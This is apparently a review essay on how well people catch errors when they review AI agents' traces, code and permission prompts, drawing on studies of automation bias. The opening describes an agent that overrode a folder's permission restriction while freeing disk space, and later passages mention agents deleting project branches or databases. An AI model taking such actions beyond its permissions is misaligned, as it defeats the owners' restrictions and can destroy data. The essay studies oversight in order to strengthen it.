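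The permission error is the most important line in the log because it showed that somebody had restricted the folder. An instruction to free space did not entitle the agent to override that restriction, and doing so would have been a breach of scope even if the folder had contained only rubbish. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about benchmark tests, where two runs can produce identical outputs even though one included an unsafe step. The paper also contrasts a coding agent that fails through a small syntax error with one that fails by deleting an entire branch of the project, a difference that a plain record of failure can hide.

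A real run may be too long to read in full. Dubois and colleagues suggest picking out runs with error messages, runs that came close to a limit and successes that took suspiciously few steps, and reading perhaps five turns before and after the moment of interest. An engineer who searched for errors here would find the denied permission and, next to it, the second attempt. To find a rare event such as a deleted database across many runs, Kirgis and colleagues advise a search that misses as little as possible, even at the risk of false alarms, since the few hits are easy to check by hand. For one server, this could mean listing every command that deleted something or used administrator rights.

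On a live system it makes sense to start with scope, because the tax records may be recoverable today and gone after the next backup. The engineer also has to know that the log is complete enough to judge scope. Kirgis and colleagues divide a log into the agent's inputs, its step-by-step execution and its outputs. The engineer needs the inputs as well as the commands, since the instructions and permissions determine what the agent was allowed to do.

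### Three ways to condense a trace

An audit like this takes time. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) went through 96 web-agent runs and labelled the steps a person would need in order to verify the answer. This took about 20 hours, although the runs averaged only 12 steps. About a quarter of the steps were relevant, and the rest were mostly navigation, failed attempts and abandoned searches. A shorter trace that keeps the relevant steps should therefore save a lot of effort.

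Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study compared three ways to shorten an agent's trace. The flowchart display showed the agent's main actions in order. The citation display gave the answer and a justification in a short text, with underlined phrases that readers could click to see screenshots. The specification display showed a checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions instead of the sequence of actions. The full trace was always available. With each display, participants judged three of the agent's finished answers, two of which were wrong.

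| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The evidence for this order is weak. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgements. Even if every judgement were independent, the true rate could plausibly be from 22% to 59% for the flowchart and from 45% to 81% for the specification. The study also used different questions for each display, so the flowchart may have had harder ones. Participants could answer that they had insufficient information, which counted as correct for both wrong answers in the citation display but for only one of the two in each of the other displays. Participants also took the longest with the specification display, which may explain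 some of its advantage.

When participants accepted a wrong answer, the most prominent reason in their written explanations was that the agent's process seemed sensible. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable."

A sensible process is poor evidence that an agent's answer is right, because agents usually follow one when they are wrong as well. One question was to find well-rated hikes in Yellowstone that at least three people with children had recommended. Almost any agent would search a travel site, pick out the highly rated trails and read the reviews. A flowchart of those steps looks the same whether the agent read the reviews well or badly. Suppose that 70% of an agent's answers are right, and that it follows a sensible plan for 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones (these numbers are also invented). By Bayes' rule, seeing a sensible plan should raise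 a reviewer's confidence in the answer only from 70% to 71%.

An outline of the process is useful for finding missing steps. For example, one participant correctly objected that the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had a child. But most of the errors were within steps the agent did carry out, and an outline leaves out the details of those steps.

Removing the process caused other problems. One participant found the context in the specification display "very torn apart", and another did not know how to fit the separate items into a decision. Participants went back to the original trace eight times with the specification, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citations. The sequence is useful because if an agent searches for the wrong city in its second step, everything after that is unreliable, and a checklist doesn't show which results depend on which. One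 participant reasoned this way and complained that the citation display made it hard because it could put the steps in reverse order. People also compared the agent's steps with the ones they would have taken, which they can't do if the steps are hidden.

A full list of steps is too long to read, a summary of the process makes a wrong answer look sound, and a checklist that leaves out the process is hard to interpret. Participants mostly asked for an overview that let them go straight to the details.

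### Faster checks and misplaced confidence

The third study tested an interface of that kind. It placed the checklist beside the full trace, and clicking a requirement or an assumption took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand but followed the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly described as complete still got a green tick. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong. They used the new interface for four and the ordinary trace for the rest.

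Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, which measure how widely individual values spread. The formula is g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s, where M₁ and M₂ are the averages, s is the standard deviation of the two groups combined, and J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

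Participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 seconds with the ordinary trace. The difference of −41.2 seconds, with a pooled standard deviation of about 61.7 seconds and a small-sample correction of about 0.97, gives a Hedges' g of −0.65. If the times follow a bell curve, about 74% of these checks with the new interface would be quicker than the average check with the ordinary trace.

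Accuracy hardly changed, rising from 73% with the ordinary trace to 77% with the new interface (g = 0.18). Each interface had 48 judgements, so this amounts to 37 correct instead of 35. The averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report for each group imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with each interface, but wrongly rejected two right answers with the ordinary trace and none with the new interface. This drop in false alarms accounts for the two extra correct judgements.

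When participants accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it with the new interface than with the ordinary trace, averaging 4.8 versus 3.6 on a seven-point scale (g = 0.85). When they accepted a right answer, their average confidence was 4.7 with the new interface and 5.0 with the ordinary trace. A team using the ordinary trace could have used reviewers' lower confidence in wrong answers to decide what to check again, but with the new interface, confidence was about the same for right and wrong answers.

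Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed. Participants also tended to check what was easy to verify, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. In the aquarium example, a reviewer could confirm that four days of tickets at $110 a day cost $440, subtract $249, get the agent's figure of $191 and feel reassured.

Zhang and colleagues found much the same pattern in a later study. Their interface picks out the web pages behind an agent's answer and shows them as live pages, with any search filters still in place. In a test with 14 people from a university, the average time among those who reached the correct answer fell from 168 seconds to 130. Accuracy was 82% instead of 75%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while average confidence rose from 4.8 to 6.1 out of seven. Some participants checked only that the agent had taken the expected actions,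 not whether those actions were right.

The software that Zhang and colleagues built to select evidence finds about 86% of the relevant pages, so a reviewer who reads only its selection may never see the page with the error. But a short list can also make a gap obvious. One agent, asked to find the nearest wheelchair-accessible bar to a museum in Philadelphia, answered from what it already knew, without relying on any web page. A reviewer who saw an empty list of evidence would notice this immediately, which they couldn't do from a fluent answer alone.

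Samples of 12 or 14 people can show that something happens, but they are too small to show precisely how often. The participant who believed the trace about the pizza order shows that a false line in a trace can mislead someone who knows about agents. The gain in speed in the third study is less certain, because its 95% confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, extends just past zero. The interval for accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so the new interface might have a large benefit that the study was too small to detect. The interval for participants' confidence after they missed an error runs from 0.01 to 1.88. It barely excludes zero, and it overstates the certainty because the calculation treats several judgements by the same person as though they came from different people. The general rise in confidence is easier to believe, because Zhang and colleagues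 also found one with different people and a different interface.

None of these studies had the comparison group needed to show how many of the missed errors were due to automation bias. The 54% catch rate in the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues may be higher than it would be in everyday work. Many participants redid the task in the browser, and several said they would not go to that much trouble in ordinary use.

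## Experiments on people checking AI output outside agent work

Researchers in aviation, medicine and education have come closer than the trace studies to showing how many errors people would have caught without the automated system. Their participants usually checked one short answer at a time. This is much simpler than following an agent's run, but it makes the causes of a mistake easier to separate.

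### Students and airline pilots

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the flight-simulator experiment in 1999. Aviation Today (2000) reported that students with the automated aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without the aid. It also reported that aided students followed 65% of the aid's wrong instructions. Each percentage is a share of only six events. Together, the aided students' two kinds of error amount to about 6% of all 100 events.

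The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing on average that it was right about 82% of the time when the actual figure was about 94%. They had good reason to check its instructions, since they thought nearly one in five was wrong and could compare them with a gauge known to be accurate. Yet 23% of the aided students followed all six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none. Telling people how reliable a system is may not help much if they already underestimate its reliability and still don't check.

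Skitka gave no baseline for the wrong instructions, but her totals imply one. The unaided students answered an average of 83.68 of the 100 events correctly, including 71.85 of the 88 on which the other group's aid worked properly. That leaves 11.83 of the 12 test events, so they must have got almost all of the wrong-instruction events right. Oddly, they were right on 99% of the test events but only 82% of the ordinary ones. Perhaps the test events were easier. If so, the aid caused errors on events that almost anyone watching the gauges would have caught.

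Airline pilots made similar mistakes. In simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, also described by Aviation Today, the alert display falsely announced an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine, although the experimenters had reminded them of five other signs of fire. The pilots said afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. The result shows that professionals can make this error, but because no group flew without the display, the experiment did not measure how much the display contributed to it.

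Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that when pilots explained their decisions, they were also likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. This is a problem for anyone who relies on interviews, because a developer who approved a bad command may sincerely recall having checked it. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect on their errors. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

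In an experiment by Skitka and co-workers, two-person crews missed events that the automated aid did not announce, and followed its wrong instructions, as often as people working alone. Training about automation bias reduced how often people followed wrong instructions but not how often they missed events. This may be because people can learn to distrust an instruction on the screen, but nothing prompts distrust when the aid gives no alert.

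### The effort of correcting an AI

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' greenhouse gas reports. Each participant saw ten tables, each with a suggested value, and marked each value correct or incorrect. The researchers had planted the errors, imitating kinds of mistakes that language models make.

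The experiment varied three things, giving eight conditions. The first three values were either all correct or all incorrect. Participants who rejected a value either had to type in the correct one or could move on. Half the participants could win a bonus of £0.75 by finishing in the top 10% for accuracy. Only the last seven tables counted towards the results, and four of those contained an error.

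Having to type a correction made people reject fewer values, both wrong and right. Accuracy, the share of the seven values that a participant judged correctly, was 68% with the typing and 66% without it. A regression that also accounted for participants' characteristics found no difference in accuracy. The typing therefore hardly changed how many mistakes people made, but they accepted more wrong values and rejected fewer right ones. That is a worse outcome when reviewing an agent that can delete a database, because accepting a wrong action can do more harm than rejecting a right one.

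Neither accuracy figure is impressive, since a participant who rejected everything would have scored 57%. The bonus had no consistent effect, perhaps because it was small and most people could not win it. The quality of the first three values made no meaningful difference either, so three early failures did not make people more wary.

Participants' attitudes to AI mattered more. A week before the task, 1,230 of them answered a survey about AI and automation. The less enthusiastic half were more accurate and missed fewer of the AI's errors, though they also rejected more correct values. The link between favourable attitudes and missed errors remained after Beck and colleagues controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. The experiment could not assign attitudes at random, so the less enthusiastic participants may have differed in some other way that made them better checkers.

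*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* reports a link in the same direction. People who accepted more of a biased AI's wrong advice were more willing to trust AI in health care. The correlation was 0.35, so one measure accounts for roughly 12% of the variation in the other. Participants were asked about trust after using the AI, so the experience may have shaped their opinions. Beck and colleagues avoided that problem by asking a week earlier.

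The kind of error mattered much more than the effort or the bonus. Participants caught 82% of errors such as two swapped digits and about 77% of cases where the AI had taken a value from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules.

The other 69% shouldn't be put down to automation bias, because Beck and colleagues had no group who read the tables without an AI's suggestion. The results for one table suggest that ignorance was a large part of the problem. The AI's value there was correct, but seeing why required knowing two methods of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% of participants got it right, so nearly four in five rejected a correct answer from the AI. Their errors came from not knowing the rules rather than from deferring to the AI, so they were wrong whether or not it was right.

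A simpler task in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* did include an unaided group. Participants classified images by their proportions of dark and light cells, and the AI's advice was biased on images with a 40/60 split. The paper reports that people with the AI made more errors on those images than people without it, while both groups made almost none on the others. The AI therefore caused the difference, although the task is very different from most people's jobs.

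### A wrong grade from an AI or a colleague

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) used the label design on 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10, and was told that either a colleague or an AI had given it. The page also listed the five parts of the student's answer and marked each as right or wrong. In the harsh version, four parts were right, so the fair grade was 8. In the lenient version, one part was right, so the fair grade was 2.

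Goulas and colleagues measured the gap between each teacher's grade and the fair one. A teacher who left the harsh grade at 5 would have a gap of 3 points. The average gap was 1.38 points when the grade came from a colleague and 1.58 when it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, they estimated that the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.50. Their headline figure of 22% is this increase as a percentage of the 1.38-point gap, not the share of teachers who deferred to the AI.

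Even with the adjusted estimate, most of the gap would have remained if a colleague had suggested the grade. Teachers moved only part of the way from 5 to 8, whoever had suggested the 5. The experiment isolates the effect of the label very well, but no teachers graded without a suggestion, so it cannot show how much the suggested 5 itself lowered their grades.

When the grade was lenient, the AI label made no significant difference. The confidence interval (−0.63 to 0.41) is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh grades, although a combined analysis found that the two cases differed. Goulas and colleagues suggest that harshness makes an AI seem competent, but their evidence is fairly weak. Teachers rated the grader's ability only after choosing their own grade, and in both versions they rated the AI as less able than the colleague.

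The effect of the label on harsh grades was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. The estimates for some of these groups overlap with those for other teachers, so it is too early to conclude that confident users of technology make worse reviewers, though they were no better than other teachers.

### Medical experts with right and wrong advice

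Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, had 28 pathology staff estimate what percentage of the cells in 20 images were tumour cells. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the threshold for a type of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 AI-aided estimates (about 7%), wrong AI advice led staff to change a correct estimate to an incorrect one. The rate must be higher among the cases where this mistake was possible, because the 560 include cases in which the AI was right and others in which the initial estimate was already wrong.

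In another 29 cases, the AI moved a wrong estimate to the correct side. By this measure, its advice did slightly more harm than good, even though the experts' estimates were closer to the truth on average when they had it. Both results can be true because a small change near 25% can reverse a decision, while a large improvement at 70% leaves the decision unchanged.

Rosbach and colleagues also measured how far people moved towards the AI. If I is a person's first estimate, A is the AI's and F is the final one, then

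reliance = |F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|)

Reliance is 0 for someone who ignores the AI and 1 for someone who adopts its answer. Suppose an expert first estimates 20%, the AI's estimate is 40%, and the expert settles on 30%. Reliance is then 10 / (10 + 10) = 0.5. If the true figure is 20%, this counts as automation bias because the expert has crossed the threshold. But Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge in their later analysis that averaging your estimate with an independent adviser's is usually sensible. Average reliance in the experiment was about 0.5.

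The two-week gap is also a problem because these estimates are notoriously variable, and some experts would probably have crossed 25% the second time even without AI. A group that made both estimates unaided would have shown how often this happens.

Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. Automation bias was equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 cases in 280 for each. In those cases, however, the final estimate was off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. Across all the images, reliance on the AI rose from 0.49 without the countdown to 0.55 with it. With only 19 cases on each side, the difference in the size of the errors is suggestive at best. Some earlier experiments found that time pressure increased reliance on automation, while others found that it reduced it.

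Two other medical experiments show much larger effects, partly because they report results separately for cases in which the AI was wrong. In *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification*, pathologists classified liver cancers with and without an AI's prediction. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. The table gives the share of cases the doctors classified correctly.

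| Cases and readers | AI right | No AI | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver cancer, harder cases | 95% | 76% | 31% |
| Liver cancer, easier cases | 98% | 92% | 65% |
| Mammograms, inexperienced readers | 80% | – | 20% |
| Mammograms, moderately experienced readers | 81% | – | 25% |
| Mammograms, very experienced readers | 82% | – | 46% |

The liver experiment nearly passes the comparison test, because the same kind of doctor worked with and without the AI. But the unaided figure covers all the harder cases, while the 31% covers only those the AI got wrong, which may have been difficult for people too. If pathologists alone would have got 60% of those cases right, the wrong advice lowered accuracy by 29 percentage points rather than 45. The difficulty of the cases is very unlikely to explain the whole drop.

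The radiologists in the experiment never read mammograms without AI advice, so the fall from 80% to 20% combines the harm from wrong advice with any benefit from correct advice. The comparison between groups of readers is more informative. Very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones when the AI was wrong, but they still misjudged more than half of those cases.

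### Cadets, soldiers and correct advice that people ignore

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

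The cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9% of rounds (20 of 516), and the public did so in 9.0% (143 of 1,592). These figures cover only the easier rounds, in which the picture contained everything a participant needed, and they include rounds in which the AI was right and nobody could make this mistake. For just the rounds with wrong AI advice, Kahn and colleagues' statistical model gives 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public.

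Kahn and colleagues think that military education and training with AI may explain the difference, though they say they can't prove it. The public had also answered three years earlier, in 2022, and did much worse in the practice rounds, identifying 52% of the aircraft correctly compared with the cadets' 77%. With two possible answers, 52% is barely better than guessing, and a person who is guessing loses little by taking advice. The difference between the groups persisted when the statistical model controlled for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

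Cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of rounds when the advice came from an AI and in 6.1% when it came from a human analyst. For the public, the rates were 12.1% and 11.1%. These rates cover right and wrong advice together, and neither difference between AI and human advice is statistically significant. The public took advice more readily than the cadets did, but there is little sign that either group gave AI advice more weight than human advice. Cadets switched more often when they read that the source had been extensively tested (8.5% of rounds) than when they read that it was still in training (4.6%).

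Kahn and colleagues also report "algorithm aversion", the rejection of correct AI advice, in about 44% of the cadets' rounds and 45% of the public's. These figures probably include everyone who did not switch answers, even those whose first answer already agreed with the AI. The AI was right in only about half of the rounds, so if the figures counted only rejections, people would have ignored nearly all its correct advice. The figures therefore don't show that algorithm aversion is a much bigger problem than automation bias.

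There is better evidence that people underuse correct advice. The experts in Rosbach and colleagues' study crossed the 25% threshold to agree with the AI in only 67 of 560 estimates. They seemed largely unwilling to accept advice that contradicted them, whether it was right or wrong. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) quotes the abstract of "Black Box Warfare", which tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a close replica of a real AI targeting system. Despite widespread fears of automation bias, the researchers found strong aversion to the AI's advice, especially in scenarios with high collateral damage.

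That result deserves weight because the participants were military personnel and the system closely resembled a real one, but it is unclear what they were averse to. An officer who rejects a strike near a school may distrust the algorithm or may not want to risk hitting the school. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a comparison with the same target recommended by a human analyst.

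People in the Israeli experiment resisted the AI less when it explained itself. But according to Kahn and colleagues' summary of Romeo and Conti's 2025 review of 35 automation bias studies, explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Both findings make sense if explanations mostly make people more willing to accept advice, whether or not the advice is right.

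Expertise seems to help, but not reliably. The radiologists' results improved with experience, and Rosbach and colleagues found that more experienced and self-assured experts relied less on the AI. But wrong advice still misled the pilots, the liver specialists and the Greek teachers, who were all doing tasks from their own professions.

### Which conditions also hold for agent review

Errors were far more common in the experiments than they will be for most reviewers of agents. The aid was wrong or silent on 12% of Skitka's events, the simulated AI was wrong on 24% of the mammograms, and more than half of the scored emissions values were wrong. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* that people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review by Lyell and Coiera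 that found more automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A good coding agent is usually and consistently right, so in this respect the experiments probably understate automation bias among its reviewers.

Divided attention carries over directly from these experiments to agent review. Skitka's students had to keep a marker on a moving target while they watched the gauges, and a developer who runs three agents while writing code is in much the same position. Time pressure is less similar, because people reviewing agents' work rarely face a ten-second countdown and are instead pressed by the amount of work waiting. Rosbach and colleagues make the same point about pathologists, whose real deadlines depend on the number of specimens.

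The effort of objecting depends on the form of review. Denying a permission prompt takes one keystroke, though the developer may then have to find another way to do the task. Rejecting a pull request usually means explaining the fault, waiting for a new version and reading it all again. Beck and colleagues' participants rejected fewer values when doing so required typing a number from a table, which is far less work than rejecting a pull request.

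The pathologists and cadets also had their own answers to defend because they gave them before seeing the AI's, which code reviewers seldom do.

The experiments differ most in how easy the evidence was to find. Skitka's students could look at a gauge, and the Greek teachers had a list of which answers were right. The delete command in the newsletter example was also easy to check. The faulty filter was harder to spot because the reviewer had to know about the shop's old accounts. It was more like the emissions errors that depended on the reporting rules, and participants caught less than a third of those. When the evidence is that hard to find, a more suspicious reviewer may just reject more of the agent's good work.

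## Experiments with planted code defects and dangerous commands

Two experiments published in 2026 planted errors in the work of coding agents. In one, programmers checked finished code. In the other, people answered permission prompts, including one for a dangerous command. In both, the participants let most of the errors through.

Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't always review its actions as carefully. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the developers who reported checking most or all of an agent's code with care, 61% also said that they frequently let some kind of action through with little scrutiny.

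### A defect that passes the tests

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks and a coding agent that edited the file directly. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and contained a silent defect in two others. In the remaining two, it failed the built-in tests, and a comment pointed to the problem. Participants could submit the code only after it passed the tests, but the instructions explained that the tests covered only basic functionality. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and ask the agent questions. The tasks came in two rounds of three, and participants saw their results from the first round before starting the second.

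In one task, the agent had to work out what each member of a club owed from a list of approved charges, refunds and cancelled charges. The defective version treated a refund like a cancellation and ignored it, when it should have subtracted it. Suppose a participant tries three inputs (the amounts are invented):

| Test input | Correct total | Total from the defective code |
|---|---|---|
| A £40 charge | £40 | £40 |
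| A £40 charge and a cancelled £25 charge | £40 | £40 |
| A £40 charge and a £40 refund | £0 | £40 |

The test with the cancelled charge is sensible, since the task required the code to handle cancellations, but it can't expose this defect, whereas the test with the refund does. Someone could also find the defect by reading the code closely.

One participant never started their last silent-defect task, which leaves 71 cases. In 65 of them, participants did something beyond running the required tests. In 40 they checked something relevant to the task's requirements, in 35 they produced evidence that could reveal the defect, and in 30 they recognised it. They fixed it in 26 of those 30 cases. They fixed two more defects without going through all these steps, including at least one that they corrected directly after reading the code. In total they fixed 28 defects, a catch rate of 39%. The table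 shows where each case ended.

| How the case ended | Cases |
|---|---|
| The participant relied on the built-in tests alone | 6 |
| The participant checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| The participant tested a relevant risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| The participant produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
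| The participant fixed the defect after a relevant check | 26 |
| The participant fixed the defect in another way | 2 |

By far the most common failure was checking only in general terms, for example by rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code. More effort of this kind would not have helped, because the supplied example gives the same answer every time. One participant who did better looked for a requirement that nobody had tested yet. They noticed that the example never mixed capital and small letters, although the requirements said that case should not matter. When they tried mixed-case input, the code failed.

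Automation bias could explain only some of the 43 misses. The four participants who recognised a defect but could not fix it had clearly not deferred to the agent. The five who produced revealing evidence seem not to have understood it, so their misses do not clearly show the strong form of the bias, in which people follow the system despite contrary evidence. In the other 34 cases, the participant never produced any evidence against the code, which fits the weak form if they could reasonably have been expected to look for it.

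Participants may still have trusted the tests more than the agent. One said that when the tests passed, "I assumed the solution was correct." That participant might well have accepted a colleague's code for the same reason. Nobody in the experiment reviewed these defects under a human author's name or without an agent, so there is no baseline for measuring the agent's effect.

The catch rate also depends heavily on which defects Dissanayake and colleagues chose. Participants fixed the refund defect in 9 of 12 cases. The hardest defect was in code that merged overlapping classes in the same room, and they fixed it in only 1 of 12. The agent had written "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than", a difference of one character, so a class from nine to ten and another from ten to eleven became a single class from nine to eleven. With six other defects, the overall catch rate could easily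 have been 20% or 60%.

Participants caught 10 of 36 defects (28%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51%) in the second. They were no more likely to check further in the second round, but their checks were more often relevant. When they had produced evidence of a defect, they recognised it in 11 of 15 cases in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second. Practice may explain part of the improvement, but participants had also just learned which of their solutions were wrong. One said the result "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". Reviewers at work are rarely told which defects they let through, so the first-round figure is probably the better guide to ordinary review.

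### Confidence, time and skill

After each task, participants rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement. Of the 43 solutions with an unfixed silent defect, 34 (79%) received a 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, confidence averaged 4.12 after a miss and 4.30 after a catch. It barely changed in the second round, even though participants had seen their results by then. A team that rechecked only the changes its reviewers felt unsure about would therefore have skipped most of the defective ones.

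Participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked, and these ratings were more informative. The average was 4.14 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other. Ten of them rated their checking higher on the one they fixed, and only one did the reverse. But people used the scale differently, so a team could use these ratings only by comparing each one with that reviewer's usual rating.

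Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This does not show that another five minutes would have helped those who missed it, since anyone who finds a defect then has to correct it and test the correction. The share of time spent without typing may be more telling. It was 62% when participants fixed the defect and 43% when they missed it, as one would expect if they had stopped to read and think. Dissanayake and colleagues also recorded eye movements with smart glasses and heart and breathing measures with a watch. Neither reliably distinguished participants who fixed the defect from those who missed it, so a device that warns reviewers of inattention is still some way off.

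Programmers who were more skilled in Python fixed more of the silent defects. The six beginners fixed about 17%, the 23 intermediate programmers 39% and the seven advanced programmers 57%. Experience with agents made no detectable difference. Some of the misses therefore seem to be due to a lack of skill, although better programmers may also be more suspicious of agents. The less skilled programmers were not correspondingly less confident, so a manager who relies on a junior developer to review an agent's output should not expect the developer to notice when the work is too hard for them to judge.

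### Does a visible failure make people more careful?

Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One recalled that an AI had cited a nonexistent article, and that this "snapped me out of it". The experiment could test whether such an effect lasts, because participants encountered the silent defects at different points in the sequence.

Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came directly after a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Taken at face value, these results mean that a visible failure makes people more alert and that a single success is enough to undo the effect.

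The 11 cases came from only six people, though, and even if every case were independent, one catch in 11 would be compatible with a true rate as high as 41%. The 9% catch rate is also oddly low. Participants fixed the silent defect about 39% of the time in rounds where it came before the visible failure, although half of those cases were in the second round, after a visible failure in the first. If the extra alertness had simply worn off, the catch rate would probably have been closer to 39% than to 9%. Perhaps reviewers trust an agent more if it has recovered from a failure than if it never failed, but it seems more likely that the six people included some weak reviewers. Dissanayake and colleagues still found a difference after adjusting for task difficulty, but they call the result suggestive. The finding gives teams little reason to plant visible failures to keep reviewers alert.

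### Judging a single line

The programmers in that experiment had to check a whole function. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) describes a simpler test, in which 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professional developers, judged one line at a time. Each programmer saw ten short functions, which they could assume were correct. Each function came with an assertion, a line of code that raises an error if the function's result breaks a stated rule. A language model had written the assertions, and half were wrong.

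Some researchers hope that people will review assertions like these instead of reading all of an agent's code. This would work only if people could tell right assertions from wrong ones. The programmers rejected 49% of the wrong assertions and 26% of the right ones. Overall, they accepted about 62% of the assertions, although only half were right, and about two in five of those they accepted were wrong. Their average confidence was close to 4 out of 5 whether or not they judged an assertion correctly.

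One function returned a sorted list of the items two lists shared, without repeats. The wrong assertion required the result to keep any repeats from the first list. Given the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function correctly returns [1], but the assertion requires [1, 1] and raises an error. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion recognised that it was wrong. Testing it with lists like these would have exposed the mistake.

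Kaufman and Murali offer two explanations for the low catch rate. People may be inclined to accept what an AI has written, or it may be harder to see that an assertion is wrong than to confirm that it is right. Their results for individual functions suggest that difficulty matters a great deal. For a function that matched brackets, 82% of programmers rejected the wrong assertion but only 18% accepted the right one, which a habit of accepting AI output can't explain. On average, the programmers did tend to accept assertions, but the experiment had none labelled as human work, so this tendency may have nothing to do with AI.

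The programmers took an average of 123 seconds to reject a wrong assertion, compared with 97 seconds to accept one. They had nothing to repair, so repair time can't explain the gap as it might with the silent defects. But checking a suspicion can also take time. When Kaufman and Murali asked ten more programmers to think aloud, those who thought an assertion was wrong often worked through an example to confirm it. The ten programmers relied at least partly on intuition in 12 judgements, seven of which were wrong, compared with four of the other 38.

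Most assertions also had a comment explaining them in English. The rest had none, so this part of the experiment does have a proper baseline. On average, comments did not make the programmers more accurate, even when they described the assertion exactly. The programmers were less accurate with comments that left out one of the assertion's conditions than with exact ones. They judged 54% of assertions correctly with an incomplete comment and 63% with no comment, though this particular difference may be due to chance. Yet they were more confident with an incomplete comment (4.25) than with none (3.99). Agents nearly always supply an explanation, usually one shorter than the code, so incomplete explanations must be common.

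Experience did not predict accuracy in this experiment, although it did in the one by Dissanayake and colleagues. The tasks may explain the difference, since an experienced programmer has many ways to test a whole function but may not have written many assertions. The assertions came from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old. Newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind, though the remaining mistakes may be harder to see.

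*When Help Hurts*, CHI 2026 map's short review of a 60-person experiment by Fan and co-workers, reports that verifying AI-assisted code partly accounted for the rise in stress and fatigue from one task to the next.

### One dangerous command

Reviewing a permission prompt takes less work than either of these tasks, since the reviewer has only a command to read. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked with Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

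The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Given the number of testers, the true human catch rate for people and commands like these is probably between 12% and 16%.

Anthropic also reports that the automated check blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people stopped 6 that the check allowed. The check blocked 937 commands in total and people stopped 143, so both stopped the same 137 commands (937 − 800). Neither stopped the remaining 110 of the 1,053 commands.

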